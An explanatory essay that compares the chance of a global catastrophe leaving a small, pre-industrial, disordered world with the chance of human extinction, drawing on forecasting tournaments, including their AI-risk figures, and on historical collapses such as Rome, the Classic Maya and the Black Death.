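# Would a global catastrophe end in a small, pre-industrial, disordered world? Comparing that risk with human extinction

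## What counts as regression, extinction and a default outcome

A global catastrophe is an event or series of events that kills a large share of the people alive. A nuclear war, a pandemic, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could do this. Some catastrophes might end in human extinction, while others might leave survivors in a small, poor and disordered world with no power stations or factories and few lasting governments.

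"Civilisation will probably collapse" and "everyone will probably die" are different claims, but in public argument people often offer evidence for the first as though it settled the second. If an engineer shows that electricity grids across the northern hemisphere would fail after a nuclear war, that is a good reason to expect hunger and disorder in cities. It is a much weaker reason to expect extinction, which requires the death of everyone, including subsistence farmers who have never had a grid connection. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. People live in too many places, and rely on infrastructure to too varied a degree, for the ruin of institutions alone to kill them all. An argument for extinction therefore needs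 a further mechanism that would kill the survivors.

### The outcomes and their cut-offs

From here on, *catastrophe* means an event or series of events that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The threshold comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The participants were subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. The median superforecaster put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

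The five-year window matters as much as the percentage. The US Census Bureau's table of historical estimates puts the world population at 443 million in 1340, shortly before the Black Death, and 350 to 374 million in 1400, a net fall of 16 to 21% over sixty years. Spread evenly, the loss would be less than 2% in any five years, far below the threshold. With a fifty-year window, the fourteenth century would probably include at least one catastrophe that met the threshold.

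The literature on *collapse* is older, and much of it is about politics. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a survey of explanations for collapse, begins with the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of socio-political complexity. The signs include a decline in specialised occupations, central control, trade and monumental building, and the break-up of the political unit that held a wide territory together. Population loss is not among these signs, so an empire can collapse into villages while most of its people survive. Here the word means something more severe, a large and lasting loss of a society's political organisation, production and population. It refers to one region unless preceded by "global".

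*Loss of industry* means that electricity, fuel, fertiliser and machine production fail across nearly all of the world for years. It does not include the loss of farming. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) explain that the two need separate treatment because industry depends on farming, but farming does not depend on industry. Industrial workers need surplus food grown by others, so a catastrophe that ended agriculture would probably end industry too. But people farmed without industry for thousands of years and could do so again.

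*Regression*, the outcome under study, means fewer than one billion people, living without industry and mostly without lasting states, for at least a century. All of these conditions must hold at once. The world of 1750 had fewer than a billion people and very little industry, but it also had lasting states such as the Qing and Ottoman empires, so a return to something like 1750 would not be severe enough to count as regression.

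The population figures below give a sense of scale. The last column compares them with the 2023 world population of 7.9 billion. That total comes from DataHub's *HYDE*, which republishes a standard database of historical population and land use.

| Date | World population, low and high estimates (US Census Bureau) | Share of 7.9 billion people who would have to die to leave that many |
|---|---|---|
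| 10,000 BC, hunter-gatherers | 1–10 million | 99.9% or more |
| Year 1 | 170–400 million | 95–98% |
| 1700 | 600–679 million | 91–92% |
| 1800 | 813–1,125 million | 86–90% |

Estimates of early populations are rough. Klein Goldewijk (2005) estimates 626 million people in 1700 and notes published figures from 410 to 679 million. He estimates that the world passed one billion shortly after 1800, whereas Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives 1835. On either date, one billion is about the largest population that the world supported before industry had spread far, so it is a reasonable ceiling for a pre-industrial world. The cut-off is still a choice, because survivors might keep far better crop varieties than farmers had in 1700. A world of 1.3 billion people ploughing with oxen would be too large to count as regression, despite resembling it in every other way.

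The table also shows that "catastrophe" covers a wide range of death tolls. A disaster that only just met the 10% threshold would kill about 790 million people and leave 7.1 billion, several times the population of 1800. At the other end, Bostrom imagines a pandemic that kills 95% of humanity while a few groups stay in quarantine. Even that would leave about 400 million people, as many as the highest estimate of the world's population in the year 1.

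The hundred-year cut-off has a more practical basis. Baum and colleagues expect that industry, if it returns at all, is more likely to return early, while people still remember what machines did and the books and tools survive. They find social conditions after the first few generations very hard to predict. After about a hundred years, nobody alive would have worked in a factory. A cut-off of fifty years would count more futures as regression, and one of five hundred would count fewer. "Lasting states" is a vaguer criterion, because there is no agreed number of years that makes a state lasting. It would also count a region of peaceful self-governing villages as stateless, however orderly it was.

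*Extinction* means the death of every human. The tournament's question also counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from the loss of a population's ability to reproduce itself, because the last generation may live for decades and might find a remedy. Bostrom points out that a species can also disappear by evolving into another one, but that does not count as extinction here. *Recovery* means the return of widespread industrial production, whatever institutions come with it, even despotic ones.

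### Where the comparison comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rises again without end. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present state. In posthumanity, technology or growth makes life radically different from human life so far, for instance in lifespan or in the number of minds.

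Bostrom gives a single collapse followed by rebuilding no family of its own. He calls the breakdown of global civilisation a "potentially recoverable setback" and then asks which path the rebuilt civilisation would take. He doubts that collapse and rebuilding could alternate forever. If each round carries some fixed chance *p* of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to a posthuman condition, the chance of still cycling after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, that is 12% after twenty rounds, and it continues towards zero. This argument concerns very long periods. Bostrom suggests a horizon of a hundred thousand years when he discusses extinction, and a century of regression is a thousandth of that. It would still be the main fact about the world for the people living through it and for anyone comparing risks over the next few generations.

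Baum and colleagues do cover that century. They also use four classes of long-term trajectory: the status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. But they divide the catastrophes into extinction, survival with neither farming nor industry, and survival with farming but no industry. Regression as defined above includes both kinds of survival, provided that lasting states are mostly absent too. On extinction, they follow earlier work by Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor, who traced a series of disasters befalling humanity and found it difficult for the population to reach zero without one decisive event. Baum and colleagues find this reasoning compelling, though they warn that unprecedented catastrophes are hard to assess.

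The two works differ on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but that permanently prevents a new advanced civilisation. In a sketch they call tentative, Baum and colleagues give roughly equal chances that a society that has lost industry but kept farming will regain industry or never do so. The sketch covers the whole period until the survivors' descendants die out, which could be many thousands of years, so it does not directly estimate the chance of recovery within a century.

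Writing about risks from AI in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish biological extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse, which they define as the permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or restore a viable civilisation, though humans may remain alive. They set no numerical threshold for such a collapse. They insist on separate evidence for severity and permanence, because a society's failure to recover by a given date doesn't show that it never will. Regression is a weaker condition than irreversible collapse, since a world that rebuilt its industry after 150 years would have regressed but not irreversibly collapsed.

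### Three meanings of "default"

People who say that collapse is "the default" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

A "default outcome" may mean the single most likely future. If the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is near the superforecasters' 9%, the default in this sense is a century without one. Which future is most likely depends on the period. Baum and colleagues think a civilisation broadly like today's is unlikely to persist into the distant future, but its survival could still be the most likely outcome for the next decade. The answer also depends on how finely one divides the alternatives, because a future with a 30% chance is the most likely one if every other future has a smaller chance.

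"Default" may instead mean the most likely result once a catastrophe has happened. Bostrom thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to end in extinction. If he is right, human survival is the default outcome of such a war, however likely the war itself is.

The third meaning is what happens if nobody acts to prevent it. For example, some projections of global warming assume no effort to cut emissions. Bostrom cites an already old set of these, with central estimates from 1.8°C to 4.0°C by the end of the century. A government that cuts emissions in response makes that outcome less likely, but doesn't show that the projections were mistaken.

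A claim that an outcome is the default can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of occurring this century, and regression would follow 60% of the time, then regression is the default after a catastrophe. But its total chance is only 6%, so it is far from the most likely future. Similarly, if an engineered disease would kill most people unless health agencies acted, but they will almost certainly contain it, then mass death is the default without prevention but is very unlikely to happen.

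### The chain of probabilities

For regression to follow from a catastrophe, several things have to happen, and each has its own probability:

P(regression) = P(*C*) × P(*L* | *C*) × P(*S* | *C*, *L*) × P(*D* | *C*, *L*, *S*) × P(*N* | *C*, *L*, *S*, *D*)

The vertical bar means "given that". *C* is a catastrophe within a stated period, such as the years to 2100. *L* is the worldwide loss of industry. *S* is the survival of some people through the century that follows, *D* is lasting disorder among them, and *N* is no recovery within that century.

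Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that others have already happened. For example, the relevant chance of industry failing across the world is the chance after a disaster has killed at least 800 million people or so, not the chance in an ordinary decade, which may be tiny. Similarly, the chance of disorder has to be judged for a world already without electricity and fuel. As Sienicki and Sienicki note of a similar calculation, the events don't need to be independent for the multiplication to work, because the conditional probabilities already account for how the events are connected. Someone who ignores the conditions and multiplies five separate small probabilities will get a result that is far too low.

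The formula is simplified in two ways. It has no separate factor for a population below one billion, on the assumption that a world without industry could not feed more people than that for long. If it could, the product would be too high. The formula also starts with a catastrophe, so it leaves out a slow decline in which resources run down and populations shrink without 10% of humanity dying in any five-year period. Baum and colleagues allow for slow catastrophes of this kind. A complete estimate would add a term for them or justify treating that term as close to zero.

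Extinction shares the first two factors:

P(extinction) = P(*C*) × P(*L* | *C*) × P(nobody survives | *C*, *L*) + P(extinction without a prior loss of industry)

Evidence for regression gets confused with evidence for extinction because anything that makes a catastrophe or a loss of industry more likely raises the probability of both. Evidence about survival moves the two probabilities in opposite directions, since extinction becomes less likely as the chance that somebody survives rises. A finding about whether islanders could feed themselves through years of failed harvests can therefore show which outcome is likelier, while a finding that power grids are fragile cannot.

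The last term covers direct extinction, with no period in which survivors live without industry. Baum and colleagues mention a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes the Earth uninhabitable. This would pass the 10% threshold for a catastrophe within moments, but it would leave no collapsed society behind. Because direct extinction skips that period, strong evidence that people would survive the loss of industry does not set an upper limit on the total risk of extinction.

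## Estimating the chance of a large enough catastrophe

The first factor in the chain, P(*C*), is the chance of a catastrophe above the 10% threshold. Counting past cases and dividing by the time covered, the usual way to estimate how often rare events happen, works poorly here. Suppose that nothing on this scale has happened in the past 500 years. A statistical rule of thumb then puts the highest plausible yearly chance, at 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of years without such an event, or 0.6%. Over 75 years, that adds up to a 36% chance of at least one catastrophe. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk by 2100 anywhere from close to zero to about one in three. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so for nuclear war the same rule gives an upper limit above 90%, which is too high to be useful.

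For disease, forecasters can use a lower threshold and count past epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament did this, according to Williams's summary of its results on biological risk. They most often calculated a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance of another such epidemic by 2100. Most forecasters ended up below that rate after adjusting for vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance, which lower the risk, and for faster travel and older populations, which raise it. But an epidemic that kills 1% is a tenth of the size needed, and there is no comparable series of past events for engineered diseases or AI, so estimates for those causes depend on judgement.

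### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some accounts swap the two numbers, including a summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute. But that summary's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there cannot have been only 80.

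Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting contests, helped recruit the superforecasters. The organisers found the experts through advertising, university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. The experts varied widely in seniority. Of the 14 specialists in biological risk, eight were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating them as a representative sample of their field.

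Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate sets of teams and asked everyone to revise. Next they merged the teams so that each contained both groups, and people revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could change its own. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted for the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

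The organisers worried that open discussion of pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from disease only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written arguments.

### Reciprocal scoring

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize for it, so for questions about dates after 2030 the organisers used a method set out by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with what other forecasters think, rather than with what happened as ordinary scoring does.

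In the 2021 version, the organiser recruits people with good track records and splits them into two independent groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. If that median is 10%, a prediction of 12% has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 16% has a squared error of 36.

It isn't obvious why this should produce good forecasts, since people could all agree on a lazy answer. The paper describes three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Any of these could become the shared answer, because a forecaster who alone gave a different number would lose the prize. Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling,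 and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three will. They can win only by matching the result of the modelling, so they have to do it too.

The argument assumes that careful people expect one another to reach the same answer. That is plausible for next year's oil price but much less so for human extinction, where people who have studied the subject for years disagree by factors of ten or more.

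The paper also considers that a forecaster who has read an obscure article might ignore it, assuming the other group has not seen it. The remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams do not correct a mistake that both groups share, because the score contains no outside check.

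In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. A later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), calls the results very promising but questions whether they would hold outside that set-up, which was closer to a related method that scores forecasts against a stand-in for the truth.

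The tournament's participants gave their own forecasts and, separately, predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The published medians come from participants' own forecasts, but the reciprocal score depended on their predictions about others, so it gave them only an indirect reason to get their own forecasts right.

### The forecasts for 2100

The table shows the median forecasts. Extinction includes a fall below 5,000 people.

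| Cause | Who forecast | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 to 1 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 to 1 |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 to 1 |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 to 1 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 to 1 |
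| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 9 to 1 |
| Any cause | All experts | 20% | 6% | 3.3 to 1 |

Inverting the ratio gives a rough probability of extinction if that cause produces a catastrophe. The superforecasters' figures imply about 2% for nuclear weapons and 18% for AI, while the AI experts' figures imply 25% for AI. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

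Leaving AI aside, the superforecasters expected large disasters to almost always leave survivors. Their median estimates for the four other causes add up to about 5.9% for catastrophe and 0.09% for extinction, a ratio of 65 to 1. The experts were more pessimistic about the human causes. Karger reports that nuclear specialists put extinction from nuclear war at 0.5%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. Williams reports that biological-risk specialists put extinction from disease at 1.01%, more than eighty times the superforecasters' figure, though only seven specialists answered. The two groups agreed on asteroids and other non-human causes, at about 0.004%. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything, since this is the one area with a long physical record.

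These sums and ratios of medians are rough. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from each listed cause, including AI, add up to 0.47%, but their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 1%. Some of the difference may come from causes missing from the list. Some may arise because the median of everyone's totals can be well above the total of the medians if a different few people give very high answers for each cause. A ratio of two medians also need not match the ratio implied by any single forecaster's answers.

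The superforecasters gave a 0.85% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. That is roughly 0.1% to 0.15% a year, with no obvious period of unusually high risk. At 0.12% a year, the risk over a full century would be about 11%.

### Between 10% dead and 5,000 alive

Regression would require the world's population to fall by about seven-eighths from today's level. The tournament's organisers asked about one threshold far below that loss and another far above it, so the medians include no separate figure for disasters large enough to cause regression.

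Subtracting each group's estimated chance of extinction from its estimated chance of catastrophe leaves 8 percentage points for the superforecasters and 14 for the experts. If a group's forecasts are consistent, the chance it gives to regression after a catastrophe this century can be no higher than this difference. The actual chance could be a small fraction of these figures, because most of the difference may come from disasters that leave several billion people alive.

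A forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, falls inside this range. Williams compares the tournament's results on disease with a 2021 Metaculus estimate of a 0.17% chance that the population falls by more than 95% by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe at 1.8% and the chance of extinction from disease at 0.012%. Together, these figures imply that roughly one biological catastrophe in ten would kill more than 95% of humanity, and that more than 5,000 people would survive in most of those cases. The comparison is weak because different people made the forecasts at different times. We also can't tell from a population figure whether industry or lasting states would survive.

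A follow-up study in April and May 2023 used a threshold of 50%, but only for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Both groups estimated the chance of a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction as well as a population fall of at least half together with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. These figures combine extinction with outcomes that people survive, so they don't show how likely each is.

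### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about catastrophe again in a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The survey used the same threshold for a catastrophe as the tournament.

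| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional forecasts, so neither row is an overall estimate. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. Faster AI may not account for all of the fivefold difference between the rows. The 2021 paper by Karger and colleagues gives a similar example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths in a world where the government requires masks, because governments impose such rules when an epidemic is bad. In the same way, rapid AI progress might be more likely in a world where hostile states are racing one another, and that world would be more dangerous even without faster AI.

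Panel members disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. That is more than ten times the chance of a catastrophe by then, even under rapid progress.

For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the median expert gave 15% under rapid progress. Of that, 10% was for AI, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. Under slow progress, the figure for AI was 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. The 2022 superforecasters' figures leave about 7 points without AI. One institute ran both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent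 studies would be. Even so, 5% to 7% is a reasonable starting value for P(*C*) without AI, and most of the disagreement about the total is about AI.

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to health this century, two of which it rated as potential causes of extinction. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists these as malicious AI, including AI-designed bioweapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely before 2100. It gave the chance of extinction from AI as 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces these numbers to the 2022 tournament, and they match its medians of 0.38% and 3%, so the commission's AI estimates are not independent support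 for the tournament's.

The commission's own modelling estimates the years of healthy life that policy could save between now and 2100. Obesity ranks first among the 15 threats without extinction potential, at 23.1 billion years. These estimates have little bearing on whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity within five years, though they may be a sensible basis for setting health budgets.

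### How far to trust the numbers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

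The error on AI matters because the superforecasters' estimate of the danger depended partly on how soon they expected advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, those who responded put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, they raised it to 1%. If such AI will arrive sooner than the superforecasters expected, their estimate of the risk is probably too low by their own reasoning.

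The forecasters' record on the other questions gives little reason to prefer 9% or 20%. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, although the group medians were clearly more accurate than the typical individual. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-run risk. Even the outcome at the end of the century may not settle the matter. The superforecasters gave a 91% chance of no catastrophe by then and the experts gave 80%, so if none occurs, that would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.14.

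People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. In a survey of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, estimates of the chance of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when people were asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when they were asked for percentages. An employee of the institute told readers of its announcement that this probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but how much less is unknown. The problem is worse for the extinction forecasts than for the catastrophe forecasts, since 0.074% is much closer to zero than 4%. The true ratios could therefore be far from those in the table.

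The choice of participants may have pushed the results in either direction. According to passages the same readers quoted, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part. He also recalled three superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks negligible. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates.

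The fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's views put extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters, but their figure for an AI catastrophe was almost the same as the full group's. Their ratio of catastrophe to extinction is therefore about 21 to 1, compared with 5.6 to 1 for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, or about 12 to 1. If people who are better at predicting others' views are also more accurate about the distant future, an AI catastrophe is more likely to leave survivors than the main table implies. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

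Four months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement. Karger and colleagues, in their 2025 article on the tournament, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed as the facts became less likely to embarrass them. In the 2023 follow-up, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Even the best short-term question the researchers could find was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap by 2030. People who gave high estimates for AI in the tournament also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may reflect different general views of how fragile the world is.

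The case for using these forecasts anyway is that the alternatives are worse. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, while accepting that its forecasts may be wrong. Before the tournament, much of the discussion relied on one philosopher's personal estimates and a quick survey at a conference. Karger argues that anyone making policy about these risks already relies on a forecast, usually an unstated one, and that writing it down as a number at least lets others dispute it.

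He recommends running any calculation with both groups' figures to see whether the conclusion changes. Replacing 9% with 20% more than doubles the total chance of regression if the later factors stay the same. The choice of figure matters much less when comparing regression with extinction, since the two outcomes largely share this factor. The cause of the catastrophe matters more for that comparison, since even the sceptical superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

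## What past collapses show about population loss and disorder

No catastrophe has ended industry worldwide, so there is no direct historical evidence for that factor in the chain. But many states have collapsed, and some societies have lost at least half their people. Those cases are evidence about how far a population falls when political order fails, and whether the disorder lasts for the century that regression requires.

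### Luke Kemp's survey of states

Luke Kemp, who studies extreme risks at the University of Cambridge, has made one of the broadest recent comparisons of past collapses. Carrington, in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, describes Kemp's book as covering the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, which a reader could easily take to mean 400 collapses. But Kemp said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that he began with about 440 states, and only a small subset of them collapsed. In the book, *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), he counts more than 300 states in his database.

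The database, MOROS (short for "Mortality of States"), lists when each state began and ended and the reasons scholars have given for its end. Kemp also used about 150 case studies of crises from Seshat, a large history database, and looked at a couple of dozen societies in depth.

Kemp's figures put the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of an empire larger than a million square kilometres at 155. Individual lifespans range from four years for China's Later Han dynasty to more than a thousand for the Byzantine Empire. But a state can end through conquest or a coup while its people keep farming and pay taxes to a new ruler. Kemp uses "societal collapse" only for cases where government, economy and population all fail together, which he considers rare. The end of a state is therefore weak evidence of the kind of breakdown that regression involves.

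MOROS also doesn't show how often disasters lead to collapse. That would require a list of droughts, epidemics and invasions that included all the ones states survived. Roman makes a related objection to theories that blame collapse on an outside shock. The Minoans of Crete had lived through earthquakes before, and Rome had withstood earlier attacks on its frontier, so a historian who blames the last shock has to explain why the earlier ones did so much less damage.

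### Why some societies are fragile

Kemp argues that societies weaken from within, through a process he calls diminishing returns on extraction. He uses the word "Goliath" for a society made up of hierarchies in which some people dominate others by force. In his account, the people at the top of a Goliath take a growing share of wealth and labour over time. Their numbers grow faster than the number of high offices, so they fight over those offices. Corruption spreads, and conquests bring in less as armies have to march further. The rulers are the best protected from the damage, so they have little reason to change course. Eventually a war, a drought or a disease brings down a state that might have survived it two centuries earlier.

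The phrase echoes an older theory by Joseph Tainter, the archaeologist whose definition of collapse appeared earlier. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and public works, which all take resources to maintain. The most useful additions tend to come first. A kingdom that has already irrigated its best land, for example, gains less from another canal but still has to dig it out every year. At some point, another layer of organisation uses more resources than it brings in, leaving the society with little in reserve for the next emergency. On this view, collapse can save money, because a province may do better by leaving than by paying to hold the whole together.

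Tainter attributes the burdens on a society to solving shared problems and Kemp attributes them mainly to exploitation, but both theories imply that two societies hit by the same shock may fare very differently. Kemp described some direct evidence for this on the podcast, citing work by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine on a series of cold periods in late antiquity, when some regions cooled by about 1°C. Societies in the regions that cooled most did not necessarily change most, and more inclusive societies coped better.

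The evidence for inequality as the main cause is weaker. Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, gives the example of Çatalhöyük, a very early town in what is now Turkey. Its houses were once similar in size, but a standard measure of inequality then doubled in three centuries, and within a few more centuries the inhabitants were gone. Wismayer reports that signs of inequality increased before the decline in almost every case. But testing the theory would also require counting the societies in which inequality rose and no collapse followed, and Kemp's own figures suggest there could be many. He cites a review of 28 premodern states in which inequality averaged more than three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Late imperial Rome was at about the same level. If Rome was that typical, its inequality does little to explain why it fell when it did.

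A statistical study of state lifespans avoids some of these problems because it doesn't try to identify causes. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study death rates, to premodern states. For each age, they calculated the share of surviving states that ended soon afterwards. The risk rose for about the first 200 years and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying rises much more steeply, doubling about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The main dataset, MOROS, covered 324 states, and 291 political units from the Seshat database produced similar results, according to the website Resilience.

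This pattern fits the view that something makes states less resilient over two centuries, but it doesn't show whether the cause is inequality, complexity or something else. It also covers every kind of ending, including conquest. An average lifespan of 326 years means that about 0.3% of states ended in a typical year. This is not the yearly risk of a global collapse, because the world today has some 205 states, and most of the endings behind the average were not collapses.

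### Five cases

Estimates of how many people died in ancient collapses are poor. Archaeologists infer population from the number of datable objects, graves and houses, which falls whether people die or move away. Written records are also weak, since a government fighting a civil war is unlikely to count its subjects carefully. Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, gives the example of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. A widely repeated estimate of 36 million deaths came from comparing censuses. Its source later reduced it to 13 million.

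Around 1200 BC, at the end of the Late Bronze Age, a network of trading states in the eastern Mediterranean and Near East collapsed in less than a century. Estimates of the population loss are as high as 75% for Babylonia and 40–60% for Greece, though Kemp thinks they are probably exaggerated. The Greek palaces fell, and Linear B, the script their clerks had used for accounts, disappeared with them. Greeks did not write again for about 400 years. But Egypt survived as a weaker kingdom, and the Hittite Empire broke into smaller states.

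**The western Roman Empire.** Kemp estimates that the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, a fall of 97%. The historian Kyle Harper, on the podcast *Why Rome Actually Fell*, puts the later figure at 50,000 to 100,000, which implies a fall of 90–95%. The city's loss was about 1.5% of the empire's peak population of 60 to 70 million, and many of the people it lost moved away when the free grain stopped. Roughly nine in ten people in the empire lived in the countryside, where losses are much harder to measure.

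What replaced the western empire differed from place to place. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), describes successor states weaker and more fragmented than Rome, and the collapse of the urban culture that had defined the ancient Mediterranean. There was far more continuity in the east. Britain had one of the worst outcomes. Kemp imagines a woman born there in AD 360 who grows up in a prosperous market town with coins, soldiers and bathhouses. By sixty, she lives in a country with no large towns, currency or administrators. Over the same years, an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed only a change in who collected the taxes.

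**The Classic Maya.** The Maya cities declined over about three centuries, from 750 to 1050. In an earlier essay for the magazine Aeon, Kemp gives a mortality rate 10–15% higher than before and notes that some areas flourished, while writing, trade and city life continued until after the Spanish arrived. If, for example, 3% of people died in an ordinary year and births had previously balanced deaths, the higher rate would shrink the population by 0.3% to 0.45% a year. If that lasted for all 300 years, the population would fall by roughly 60–75%, but the loss in any five-year period would not be much more than 2%.

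**The Black Death.** In the mid-fourteenth century, plague killed as much as half of Europe's population within a few years. That loss is comparable to the estimates for Bronze Age Greece and happened far faster, but the states of Europe survived, and England and France continued the Hundred Years' War. One reason may be that plague left fields, ploughs and barns intact, so each survivor had more land and equipment than before. A nuclear war or several years of failed harvests would not spare the means of production.

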